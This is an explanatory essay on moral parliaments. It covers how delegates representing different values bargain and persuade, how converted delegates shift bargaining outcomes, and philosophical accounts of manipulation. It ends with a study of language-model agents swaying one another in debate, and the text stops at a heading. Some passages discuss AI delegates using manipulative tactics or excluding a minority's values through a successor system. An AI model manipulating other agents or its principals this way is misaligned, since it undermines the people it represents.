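# Persuasion and Manipulation Among Delegates Who Represent Different Values

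## Delegates, principals and the moral parliament

A moral parliament is a procedure for making a decision when several sets of values bear on it and nobody can settle which is right. Each set of values has delegates who argue, bargain and vote on its behalf. A delegate's principal is the person or group whose values the delegate represents, and the weight of a set of values is its share of the seats. Some moral parliaments are imagined to help one person think, while others would be real bodies of people or AI agents.

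Delegates who talk before they vote can change each other's minds while the principals they represent are absent. A delegate may be swayed by a good argument or by a skilled talker, and its principal may not have agreed to either change. The problem is to determine when such a change is legitimate, when it is manipulation (which philosophers define in several competing ways), and whether any rules could let delegates argue without letting the best persuaders win everyone else's votes.

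### Seats, negotiation, vote

The moral parliament began as a way for one person to decide what to do when she is unsure which moral theory is right. If she is 51% confident in one theory and 49% in another, acting only on the first ignores a theory she finds almost as likely. She could instead score every option under every theory and average the scores, weighted by her confidence in each theory. But this requires a common scale for theories that share no unit, and a theory that assigns enormous stakes to a choice can then dominate her decisions even if she barely believes it.

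In *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about joint work with his colleague Toby Ord, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability she gives it. The delegates bargain for support and then vote, and she does what the parliament decides. Bostrom's example is a person who gives a 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of happiness. The egoists mostly get their way. The utilitarian delegates give up their say on most issues to win the few that matter most to them, so the person might donate part of her income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom called the parliament a metaphor and did not think it literally correct.

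*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives a fuller version. In the simplest case, a moral theory gets one seat out of a hundred for each percentage point of confidence in it. Delegates negotiate before they vote, and can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Because confidence alone determines the number of seats, delegates gain nothing by claiming that every question is vitally important, and can only choose where to use the influence they have.

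Newberry and Ord illustrate the method with a dinner order. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 count only human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 count the welfare of pigs but not of clams, and want the linguine. Ten count all animals and want the curry, and 20 hold that eating pork is always wrong. If Kira followed her favourite theory, she would order the pie. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry because nobody strongly objects to it, even though it is the first choice of few delegates. They judge this informally, without figures for how much each side minds each dish.

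### A lottery that only the delegates believe in

The curry wins only if the larger groups have some reason to care what ten delegates think. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, they often have none, because any bloc with 51 seats can ignore everyone else. Newberry and Ord therefore favour proportional chances voting. Each delegate votes for one option, and a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Ten votes give an option a 10% chance of winning, so a majority that dreads this option has a motive to offer the ten delegates something they would like nearly as much.

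The drawback of a lottery is that it will eventually pick an option that almost everyone rejects. Bostrom's sketch already included a solution, which Newberry and Ord adopt. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes actually wins. Their belief preserves the incentive to compromise, and the actual rule prevents an unpopular option from winning by chance.

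This works because the delegates are imaginary, so one can stipulate that they never find out. Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would discover the trick, at least over time. A standing assembly of people or AI agents would therefore probably have to actually run the lottery or do without the incentive.

Bostrom and Ord left much else about the model open. In a follow-up comment, Bostrom said that they wanted to rule out blackmail among delegates but had not fully specified the ban, and that they had not defined who sets the agenda. The comment is reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 attempt by members of the forum LessWrong to formalise the model. Delegates who consider many choices at once have more to trade, but it becomes much harder to work out what they would agree on.

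### From one person's doubts to many people's values

Under these rules, the delegates don't have to represent theories held by one person. If seats are allocated by the share of a population that holds each view, instead of by degrees of confidence, the same procedure becomes a way to act on the values of many people.

One such use comes from work on what a very powerful AI system should aim at. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that it should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agree. For cases where they disagree, Yudkowsky's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, points to Bostrom's parliament, in which a small group that cares intensely about animals could protect them against a majority that cares only a little. Tarleton (2010), in a report also titled *Coherent Extrapolated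 Volition*, describes a two-stage variant in which each person's preferences first go through factual correction and reflection, and only then do the resulting idealised people negotiate. Muehlhauser and Williamson, in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, apply the method to a single person. They imagine a parliament whose members are versions of that person, extrapolated from different moments and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another.

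### The reservoir

In a hypothetical parliament, 100 delegates must decide whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. Forty represent total welfare and want the reservoir because it would supply a large city with cheap water. Thirty-five represent duties to the ancestors buried in the valley. The other 25 represent the rule that nobody should have to move without their consent, and some of the villagers refuse to leave. The proposed compromise is a smaller, more expensive dam. It would store less water but keep the graves dry and displace only a few households, most of whom would probably agree to leave.

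If every delegate votes for its favourite option, 40 vote to flood the valley and 60 vote to leave it alone. Under proportional chances voting, the valley then has a 40% chance of being flooded.

Suppose each side rates the options on its own scale, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In this invented example, the welfare delegates rate the small dam 0.5 and the other two groups rate it 0.8. The lottery is worth 0.4 to the welfare delegates, who get their way 40% of the time, and 0.6 to everyone else. All 100 delegates have reason to vote for the small dam because each rates it above the lottery, and nobody needs to compare one side's scale with another's.

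### Votes, beliefs and values

Suppose one ancestor delegate announces that it will vote to flood the valley after all. The tally will record a switched vote, which could have at least three different explanations.

The delegate may have changed only its vote. Perhaps the welfare delegates promised to protect an older burial ground elsewhere in return. In that case, the delegate still thinks that flooding the valley wrongs the dead, but it has accepted that wrong to prevent a worse one.

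It may have changed a factual belief. Suppose parish records show that the villagers' great-grandparents moved all the graves to a churchyard over the hill. The delegate cares about the ancestors as much as before, but now believes their graves are no longer in the valley.

The delegate may instead have undergone a value shift, a change in what it treats as worth pursuing. It may have come to think that the dead have no claims on the living, and that graves matter only so far as they comfort the people who visit them.

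One way to tell these apart is by what would make the delegate switch back. A delegate that switched as part of a trade would switch back if its trading partner broke the promise, and one that changed its belief because of the parish records would do so if they turned out to be forged. Neither discovery would win back a delegate that has stopped believing in duties to the dead.

Yudkowsky relies on the same separation in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay. In his example, a man reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An AI system that copied his choice would give him the bleach. If the system could separate his values from his beliefs and correct his mistake with its own better information, it would give him water. Yudkowsky only supposes that this separation is possible, and warns that an accurate model of how humans decide would be very messy. Some claims are also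 hard to classify as either factual or moral. "The dead cannot be harmed" might be a fact about what harm is or a moral view stated as a fact, and an ancestor delegate who accepts it has arguably changed both its beliefs and its values.

The sorting matters because each case affects the principal differently. People who honour their ancestors would presumably want their delegate to know where the graves are, and they may welcome a good trade. It is much less clear that they would want a delegate who no longer shares the values they sent it to represent.

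### Bargaining and persuasion

Bargaining means reaching agreement by exchanging concessions, without changing either side's values. Persuasion means changing what another delegate believes or values by communicating with it, fairly or unfairly. The promise about the older burial ground was a bargain. Showing the delegate the parish records was persuasion, and so was whatever convinced it that the dead have no claims.

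Most of the formal work concerns bargaining. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats each moral theory as a player with a fixed function that assigns a value to every option. In this model, no player can change another's function. Newberry and Ord's vote trades, new options and compromise deals are also bargains.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that delegates could trade changes to their own values instead of promises about votes. A welfare delegate might agree to care slightly more about graves if an ancestor delegate agreed to care slightly more about cheap water, with each changing as little as possible. The participant saw this as a rough analogue of persuasion, though the values change through exchange rather than argument. Under the proposal, every delegate would return to its original values after the vote,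 so that no principal would permanently lose its representative.

A delegate who has truly been won over does not return to their original view. This changes the bargaining as well as the vote because, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain, what a party will accept depends on what happens if the talks fail. They call this the disagreement point. A party with little to gain from agreement has a stronger bargaining position. Moral theories do not literally walk out of talks, so somebody has to choose the disagreement point. A natural candidate is the lottery in which each theory's favourite option wins with a probability equal to the theory's weight.

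In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with showing that the lottery can give enormous power to delegates who sincerely want to make others suffer, because the other delegates would concede almost anything to avoid even a 1% chance of such a delegate winning. The reservoir parliament has no such delegates, so the lottery is adequate there.

### Twenty delegates change sides

Suppose the welfare delegates persuade 20 of the 35 ancestor delegates to adopt their goals and their ratings of the options. Sixty delegates now favour flooding the valley, and 40 (the remaining 15 ancestor delegates and the 25 consent delegates) favour leaving it alone.

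| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flooding if there is no deal | 40% | 60% |
| Worth of that lottery to the welfare side | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Worth of the small dam to the welfare side | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worth of that lottery to the opponents | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Worth of the small dam to the opponents | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The small dam is as good as it was before the conversions. But the welfare side now expects 0.6 if the talks fail and only 0.5 from the small dam, so it has no reason to accept the dam as it stands. The opponents need a deal more than before and have less to offer in return. If the option with the most votes wins instead when talks fail, the delegates will vote 60 to 40 to flood the valley, where before the conversions they would have voted 60 to 40 to save it.

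The welfare side has less reason to compromise, which is not the same as none. Delegates can split their votes between options, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution, gives an idea of the terms. For each possible agreement, take every side's gain over the disagreement point, raise it to the power of that side's weight, and multiply the results:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

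Here u is what the agreement is worth to a side, d is what disagreement is worth to it, and p is its weight. The agreement with the largest product is the solution. Before the conversions, the formula selects the small dam for certain. Afterwards, if the converts' seats count towards the welfare side, it selects a package in which 62 delegates vote for the small dam and 38 for flooding. In a genuine lottery that is a 38% chance that the graves go under water. By the standards of the people who sent the ancestor delegates, the expected result has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.5. (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of the weighted average to their own bargaining approach, so these figures are better read as an illustration than as the correct answer.)

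Those people have not changed their minds. If they had, a new allocation would have given the welfare side more seats, and a higher chance of flooding would have been the right result. The ancestor view still holds 35 seats, but 20 of its delegates now serve the welfare side. This is capture, in which a delegate comes to serve another side's values and its principal loses the influence that its weight was supposed to secure. The loss is the same whether the 20 delegates heard a sound argument about the dead or fell for a trick.

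## Should delegates be open to persuasion at all?

If a principal can lose the same seats to a sound argument as to a trick, the simplest protection is to choose delegates whose values nobody can change. These delegates could still trade, devise compromises and vote. We can stipulate that an imaginary delegate has fixed values, but even the most carefully chosen people and AI agents may drift, so for them fixed values are at best a goal.

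### Delegates with fixed values

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives each moral theory a representative who ranks the options exactly as the theory does. The decision-maker gives each representative control of a share of her resources equal to her confidence in that theory. Two representatives make a deal only if both gain from it.

Such representatives can still cooperate. In one example, floodwater threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The decision-maker can save all the giraffes, save all the canaries, or leave both shafts open, in which case some of each survive. She is evenly torn between the philosopher Peter Singer's view that a canary's life matters as much as a giraffe's and Shelly Kagan's view that it matters less (a quarter as much, in this example).

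| | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Leave both shafts open | 16 | 8 |

If the representatives tossed a coin for control, Singer's could expect a value of 15 and Kagan's 7.5. Both do better by leaving the shafts open, and they can agree on this without changing their minds about canaries. If Singer's representative had instead persuaded Kagan's that all these lives matter equally, they would have saved the canaries and let every giraffe drown. On Kagan's view, that outcome is worth 5, while leaving the shafts open is worth 8.

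In another example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a representative pleads and fails. George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car when a charity asks him to save a child's life with the money. He is confident in commonsense morality, which permits him to do either, but he also gives some weight to Singer's view that keeping the money would be seriously wrong. Kaczmarek and colleagues picture Singer's representative begging while the commonsense representative looks on with folded arms. Singer's representative has nothing to offer in exchange, so George may donate only the share that matches his confidence in Singer's view and spend the rest on the car. They count this as an advantage, because a person can take a demanding theory seriously without having to live entirely by it.

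In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, one participant wanted delegates to have as few opportunities as possible for human-style persuasion, such as pleading, slanted framing, flattery and deceit. Because moral reasoning is hard, the participant thought it should happen inside each theory, so that the parliament's designers would not have to model it. Yudkowsky, whose comment appears in the same thread, wanted delegates who would not negotiate quite like real agents, and gave threats as an example. Someone replied that threats were only one of the problems that might come from giving delegates real intelligence. Delegates inside a superintelligent AI might invent many unexpected tactics, and these might not lead to better decisions. The same person suggested that delegates follow a fixed algorithm for accepting or rejecting deals.

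Limiting delegates to accepting or rejecting deals restricts them much more than fixing their values does. Somebody in the reservoir parliament had to think of the small dam, and a delegate limited in this way never would have. A delegate can invent new ways to achieve its goals without changing the goals themselves.

Delegates with fixed values can still lose influence. Another participant in the thread described a problem that two workshops had tried to solve. An AI system whose values combine several value systems, each with a vote, considers building a more powerful successor that would represent only some of them. Those included vote in favour and the others vote against, so a majority can permanently exclude a minority without persuading anybody. None of the voting rules the workshops tried reliably prevented this.

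### Counting an argument twice

In Newberry and Ord's parliament, a theory's power depends only on how confident the principal is in it, so the principal has a reason to object even when a delegate changes its values in response to a good argument.

Suppose George read Singer's argument years ago, was impressed, and now gives Singer's view 20 of his 100 seats. The Singer delegates then repeat the argument in the chamber and convert 40 of the 80 commonsense delegates, which brings their side to 60. George has not learned or reconsidered anything. The same argument has affected the outcome twice, first through the weights he set and then through the delegates it converted.

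The objection is weaker if George has never come across the argument. In that case, its success with his delegates may suggest how he would respond. But someone could simply tell him about it, and he might find a flaw that his delegates missed. If he were convinced, he could change the weights himself.

Double counting is also less of a concern when seats follow the share of a population that holds each view. The ancestor view has 35 seats because of how many people hold it, and those people may never have heard the case against it. They can still object that their seats now support a view they reject. Whether this objection holds even if they would have accepted the argument depends on what their delegates owe them.

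### Where persuasion enters the formula

The weighted Nash bargaining solution, the formula used for the reservoir, shows how a change of mind becomes a change of weight. It raises each side's gain over failed talks, (u − d), to the power of that side's weight, p, and multiplies these terms together. Bargaining treats u, d and p as fixed and selects the option with the largest product. Persuasion changes u, either through new facts or through a value shift. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, a theory judges an act with uncertain results by its expected value, the average over the possible results weighted by their probabilities. New facts change those probabilities, while a value shift changes how the theory values each result.

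When a delegate adopts the other side's valuation, the effect is the same as moving some of p. If each of 100 delegates is a separate player with a weight of 0.01, then 50 delegates with identical values have the same effect as one player with a weight of 0.5, because xᵃ × xᵇ = xᵃ⁺ᵇ. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this clone independence and consider it a virtue, because splitting one's confidence between two identical copies of a theory should make no difference. It also means that 20 converts add 0.2 to the weight of the side they join and take 0.2 from the side they leave.

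For a simple case, suppose two sides can reach any agreement on the curve x² + y² = 1, where x is what the agreement is worth to side 1 and y is what it is worth to side 2. A side that gets everything it wants receives 1, and both receive 0 if talks fail. If side 1 has weight p, the formula maximises xᵖ × y¹⁻ᵖ. At the maximum, p/x² = (1 − p)/y², and combining this with the equation for the curve gives

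x = √p and y = √(1 − p)

| Weight of side 1 | Worth to side 1 | Worth to side 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Two sides with 50 delegates each get 0.71. If 20 delegates then leave side 2 for side 1, side 1 gets 0.84, and the agreement is worth only 0.55 by the values of side 2's principals. (A participant in the 2014 thread worked out the case of nine delegates against one on the same curve and got 0.98 and 0.16, which is a slip. The correct figures are in the last row.)

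These figures assume that failed talks are equally bad before and after the conversions. If failure instead means a lottery between the two sides' favourite options, the converts also improve side 1's fallback, from 0.5 to 0.7. The results are then about 0.89 and 0.46.

The damage also depends on which compromises are available, because a good one can protect a principal against a few conversions, though not against many. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which each side's favourite option is worth 1 to it and 0 to the other side, while a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. If failed talks are worth nothing to either side, the formula selects the compromise at any weight between 0.3 and 0.7. Starting with 50 delegates each, one side could therefore lose 20 to the other without changing the outcome. If it lost 30, the formula would select a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the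 compromise and a one-third chance of the other side's favourite, and the losing side's expected value would fall from 0.7 to about 0.47.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt once preferred a weighted average to bargaining, but they leave the choice open in the 2024 version of their paper. Conversions would still do harm under averaging. If the two sides' scales are comparable, the agreement on the curve with the highest weighted average after 20 conversions gives side 1 about 0.92 and side 2 only 0.39.

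### What fixed delegates would miss

Openness to facts is easy to defend. An ancestor delegate that refused to check the parish records might use all its influence to protect empty graves. But it can learn which graves are empty without changing its values, so its need for facts is no reason to let other delegates change those values.

Newberry and Ord call their parliament an optimistic proposal because it assumes that moral theories can engage in dialogue and reach genuine compromise. The dialogue they describe consists of trades, deals and new options, so their proposal doesn't necessarily support making delegates open-minded. Kira's delegates could all vote for the lentil curry while disagreeing about whether eating a pig is wrong, or why.

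A better reason for openness is that many principals don't have a complete set of values for a delegate to hold fixed. In the 2014 thread, one participant had little confidence in any explicit moral theory and wanted to give some seats to System 1, psychologists' name for fast, intuitive judgement. The participant could not say in advance how those delegates would vote. People who honour their ancestors may similarly feel strongly about the graves without having considered whether moving them with proper ceremony would be acceptable. Their delegate has to work this out, and other delegates' arguments may help. Persuasion can then fill a gap in the principal's values without replacing any of them, although an observer may find it hard to tell which has happened.

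Principals may also want to find out whether their present values are right. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Value uncertainty and the singleton scenario* (2010), a forum post comparing bargaining with standard decision theory, objected that delegates who negotiate would place no value on this kind of information. The commenter compared learning something new about morality to pressing a button that randomly raises some delegates' vote shares and lowers others'. Nobody can expect new evidence to favour a particular view, because anyone who did should already be more confident in that view. Each delegate's expected gain in votes is therefore zero, and none will give up much to press the button, even if the principal would give up a great deal.

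With the curve above, the delegates would give something up to avoid learning. Suppose the sides have equal weight, and a test is equally likely to shift the weights to 70:30 in either direction. Each side would end up with 0.84 or 0.55, an average of 0.69. Without the test, each gets 0.71, so both sides vote against it.

One commenter suggested that each delegate should predict the result by assuming its own values are correct. If side 1's view is correct, the test has a 70% chance of favouring it, so side 1 expects 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.55, or about 0.75. Side 2 makes the same calculation for its own view, and both now want the test. Another commenter worried that this would fix the conclusion in advance. The reply was that a delegate may expect a favourable result but cannot reinterpret an unfavourable one as support.

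This repair lets the principal learn without converting any delegates, because the test changes how many votes each delegate has but not the values it represents. The objection is therefore a strong reason for principals to keep learning, but a much weaker one for delegates to be open to value shifts. The objection may also hold the parliament to too high a standard. In the same discussion, a reply evidently by Toby Ord described bargaining as a way to get hard cases mostly right, and said that he and Bostrom did not think it a very plausible candidate for the one correct method. Still, the problem remains open. The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, which develops an earlier version of Kaczmarek and colleagues' approach, lists the value of moral information first among its open questions.

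Another option is for principals to do their learning before the delegates meet, as in Muehlhauser and Williamson's parliament of extrapolated selves. But waiting can rule out some deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers deals about the world after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). It points out that early deals don't benefit from later reflection, but that some deals are possible only while the parties are uncertain. For example, two groups that don't know which of them will end up with most of the power can agree to protect each other. Once one group has gained the advantage, the other may have nothing left to offer.

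### Mandates and trustees

Political theorists have a much older version of this dispute. Some hold that elected representatives have a mandate and should vote as their constituents instruct. Others hold that representatives are trustees, chosen for their good judgement, and should use it. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee view in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament. He thought it absurd for one group to hear the arguments while another, perhaps three hundred miles away, made the decision.

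Burke's point counts against sending every new argument back to the principals. The villagers' distant relatives don't hear the whole debate, and a summary might leave out whatever made an argument convincing. Someone consulting an imaginary parliament doesn't have this problem, because the debate takes place in her own head.

However, Burke also believed that Parliament served one nation with a common interest, and contrasted it with a congress of ambassadors from hostile powers. A moral parliament is closer to the congress, since its members disagree about what is worth pursuing. A member for Bristol who changes his mind about a tariff can say he has found a better way to serve the country, Bristol included. An ancestor delegate that stops believing in duties to the dead cannot defend the change this way, because the delegates have no common goal.

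Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that representatives should use their own judgement, but should act in their constituents' interest and be responsive to them. They should not normally be at odds with their constituents' wishes, and when they are, they owe an explanation. Her account suits delegates who represent people better than those who represent theories. A person can be mistaken about her own interests, so a delegate may sometimes serve her by going against her stated opinion. Utilitarianism has no interests separate from its verdicts, so a utilitarian delegate who rejects those verdicts no longer represents it.

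Trustees also answer to voters. Burke supported freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, both unpopular in Bristol, and he withdrew from the 1780 election there when it was clear he would lose. A principal who can follow the debate and replace a delegate can risk sending one with an open mind, but a delegate with fixed values is much safer for a principal who can do neither.

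## Influence that bypasses reason

A principal who sends an open-minded delegate presumably wants it to be persuaded by good arguments and not by tricks. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with both rational persuasion and coercion, which suggests that a manipulator bypasses the listener's reason instead of appealing to it as an honest persuader does. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats this as one of three main approaches to defining manipulation, along with defining it as trickery or as pressure.

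Influence can bypass reason in several senses, and the same case may count as bypassing it in one sense but not in another. Suppose an ancestor delegate in the reservoir parliament spends an hour describing the graveyard after the valley fills. The delegate describes silt settling over the names on the headstones, and a woman who rows out every spring to drop flowers roughly where her grandmother lies. All the delegates already knew the water would cover the graves, but one welfare delegate leaves convinced that flooding a graveyard is wrong even if nobody alive would mind.

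### Leaving reason out entirely

On the most literal reading, a manipulator changes what someone does without involving her reasoning at all. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, gives two examples from other philosophers. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who can control another man's brain and so determine his choices. In a story by Alfred Mele, a dean wants a professor to work harder, so he hires psychologists to brainwash her and replace the values that were holding her back.

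According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Eric Cave holds that someone who influences a person by engaging motives she doesn't know she has commits "motive manipulation". The graveyard speech would count if it worked by stirring a fear of drowning that the welfare delegate was unaware of. If the delegate thought about the graves and changed its mind, the speech wouldn't have bypassed its reason.

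Noggle objects that this is too strict. The target of a guilt trip, emotional blackmail or exaggeration still thinks about what to do, yet most people would call all three manipulation. Gorin makes the same point with the example of Jones, a US presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones quotes Scripture in public, although he is very sceptical that any of it is true. Some voters infer that he is like them and vote for him for that reason. Gorin thinks Jones has manipulated these voters, even though Jones's plan depends on their reasoning, because a voter who couldn't draw the inference would have no reason to support him.

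A welfare delegate could do the same by quoting the ancestors' own prayers in favour of the reservoir. A parliament that banned only the literal bypassing of reason would prevent tampering with a delegate between sessions but permit almost anything a delegate could say in a debate.

### Influence that the listener cannot see

On a less demanding version, manipulators bypass *conscious* reasoning by influencing people in ways they don't notice. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested an early form in 1981, in which the target doesn't know or understand how someone is influencing her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily detect it by trying to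 work out what was affecting her decision. They consider nutrition labels harmless because the labels openly help people decide. They think a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, though this might still be justified.

On this account, whether the graveyard speech was manipulative depends on what the welfare delegate understood about it. An hour-long speech in open session is hardly hidden, and a delegate that knows a sad story has moved it can allow for that. But suppose the speaker had studied the delegate's past votes, noticed that it gives way to stories about grandmothers, and included one for that reason. The delegate would then hear the story without knowing why it was there.

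The usual objection is that some manipulation is open. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim, and the target of a guilt trip often knows what the other person is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at covert influence. They argue that once people realise someone is trying to influence them, they take this into account when deciding what to do. Susser and colleagues would call someone who often uses open guilt trips manipulative, but would say that the person succeeds in manipulating others only when they are unaware of it.

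This is a fair account of guilt trips that work only while the target doesn't see through them, but it is much less convincing for nagging. The teenager never tried to hide anything, and the parent gives in because the nagging is unbearable, even when the parent fully understands it. Other philosophers say that manipulators hide their intentions rather than their methods, but the teenager's intentions are just as obvious. Hidden influence therefore seems to be an important kind of manipulation, but not the only kind.

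### Appeals to feeling

Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On one version of this idea, manipulators introduce non-rational influences into someone's deliberation, openly or not. That would cover the open guilt trip and probably the graveyard speech, which contained nothing new to the delegates and worked by making them picture what they already knew.

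However, the same reasoning would condemn much innocent influence. Noggle's examples include graphic warnings about smoking, which may contain no new information, and dressing up for a job interview, though the interviewer learns little from it about what the applicant is like on other days. His most important example for a moral parliament is the Golden Rule. Appealing to it means asking others to imagine being on the receiving end of what they plan to do, and this often works more through feeling than through facts. A consent delegate might ask the others to imagine strangers carrying the furniture out of their own homes. Counting that as manipulation would mean counting much ordinary moral argument as manipulation too.

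One could reply that feelings can be reasonable. Pity is an appropriate response to suffering, so an appeal to pity may show somebody a reason. But the definition then has to separate appropriate appeals to emotion from inappropriate ones, and Noggle points out that drawing this line is close to the question the definition was meant to answer. Delegates in the reservoir parliament would disagree about where the line falls. An ancestor delegate thinks horror is the right response to a flooded grave, while a welfare delegate who missed the speech may see that as horror at a harm nobody suffers.

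### Making people respond worse to reasons

Several philosophers have dropped the idea that manipulation bypasses reason and focus instead on the harm a manipulator does. Jason Hanna, also cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that at least some manipulation consists in using non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. An appeal to the Golden Rule would not be manipulation of this kind, provided that imagining the other person's position helps people see what they have reason to do. Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either act against those reasons or do the right thing for the wrong reason. He thinks a manipulator exploits the target's capacity to reason instead of bypassing it, which describes Jones's use of Bible verses well.

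This version lets us distinguish between different effects of the same speech. Suppose the welfare delegate had left the grief of living relatives out of its calculations until the woman in the boat reminded it. That reminder improved its reasoning, because a welfare delegate should count grief. But the delegate now also objects to flooding graves that nobody visits. Whether that is an improvement too depends on whether the dead have claims on the living. The ancestor delegates would say it has noticed a reason that was always there, while its former colleagues would say it has let emotion override its judgment.

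Applying the test here requires first deciding who is right about the dead, and the parliament exists because nobody can settle that. Noggle raises the general difficulty when he asks which reasons a manipulator interferes with, since philosophers distinguish objective, subjective, moral and prudential reasons, among others. Using the delegate's own reasons doesn't help much, because almost any value shift makes a delegate respond worse to its reasons if we judge by the values it held before the speech, and almost none does if we judge by the values it held afterwards.

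### Sound arguments in the wrong hands

All these versions locate the fault in manipulation's effect on the listener, but Gorin argues that a manipulator can leave the listener's reasoning intact. In one of his cases, you plan to tell someone an enormous lie in two months, and you spend those months gaining her trust with sensible advice and sound arguments. But you have to leave the country before you can tell the lie. Everything she learned from you was well supported, and trusting you did her no harm. Gorin thinks that if she found the plan in your journal, she could still reasonably say you had manipulated her.

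In another case, a presidential candidate named Green cares only about global warming but knows she would lose if she made it the centre of her campaign. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, wins, and starts cutting emissions against the wishes of most of her voters. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the correct ones, so the voters had good reasons to support them. He still thinks Green acted manipulatively, because she chose her platform only for its popularity.

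Gorin concludes that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good, so they will use good reasons when those work better. Noggle quotes a later definition in which Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target's rationality is unharmed. On this view, the graveyard speech is suspect if the speaker would have told any story that worked, true or not.

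One could reply to Gorin that the plan was manipulative but the individual arguments weren't. Gorin also doesn't think that manipulation is always wrong. Still, his cases show why a principal cannot rely on the record of a debate to detect manipulation. In the case where the speaker never told the lie, a transcript of those two months would look exactly like one of honest advice. To recognize the manipulation, the principal would have to know what the speaker would have said if bad arguments had worked better.

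### Bypassing in a language model

Literal bypassing has a fairly clear counterpart when the delegate is a language model. Somebody could retrain the model or alter its internal states while it runs, much as the dean's psychologists altered Beth. A message from another delegate is different because the model processes it like any other text.

The other versions are harder to apply, partly because it is unclear what it would mean for an influence to escape a model's conscious attention. Many of the definitions also require intent, and a model that has learned which messages change minds may have nothing like a human intention to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative by Michael Klenk that fits such a model better. Klenk defines manipulators as careless, in the sense that they use a method of influence without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the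 target.

"Reasoning" is also ambiguous. Models often write out their reasoning before answering, but they may also weigh an argument while reading it. If a message changes a model's answer before the model has written anything, it has bypassed the written reasoning, but the model may still have weighed the message while reading it.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,400 questions. A third are about knowledge and reasoning, a third about values and moral judgement, and a third about safety and when to refuse a request. One is whether a school should group pupils by ability if this raises average results but widens the gap between the best and worst. There are reference answers for 1,700 of the questions but not for the other 700, which include the one about the school.

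They tested three small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Three copies of the same model first answered each question separately, then read one another's responses and answered again, for three rounds. In the control condition, called reflection, each copy reconsidered its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others. Comparing the two conditions separates the effect of reading peers' responses from that of having more time to think.

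Batra and colleagues studied when an agent changed its mind by looking at responses in which it switched answers, excluding questions with numerical answers. They went back and forced it to answer right after it had read the messages, before it had written anything. If that answer matched the one it eventually gave, they counted the change as already settled by then.

| Answer changes already fixed before any written reasoning | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
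|---|---|---|---|
| After reading peers | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| After reflection alone | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

Some questions are easier to change one's mind about than others, so the researchers also compared the two conditions on questions that produced changes in both. The average gap between conditions was 41 percentage points for Qwen, 16 for Llama and 36 for Gemma.

They tried two further controls on Qwen. Inserting neutral filler before the forced answer left the gap about as large as before. Inserting the model's reasoning for a different question shrank the gap from 43 points to under 5, with 52.6% of changes matching in debate and 48.0% in reflection. Many of the questions have only two options, where a guess would match about half the time, so the irrelevant reasoning may have made the forced answers close to random.

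### Deciding while reading

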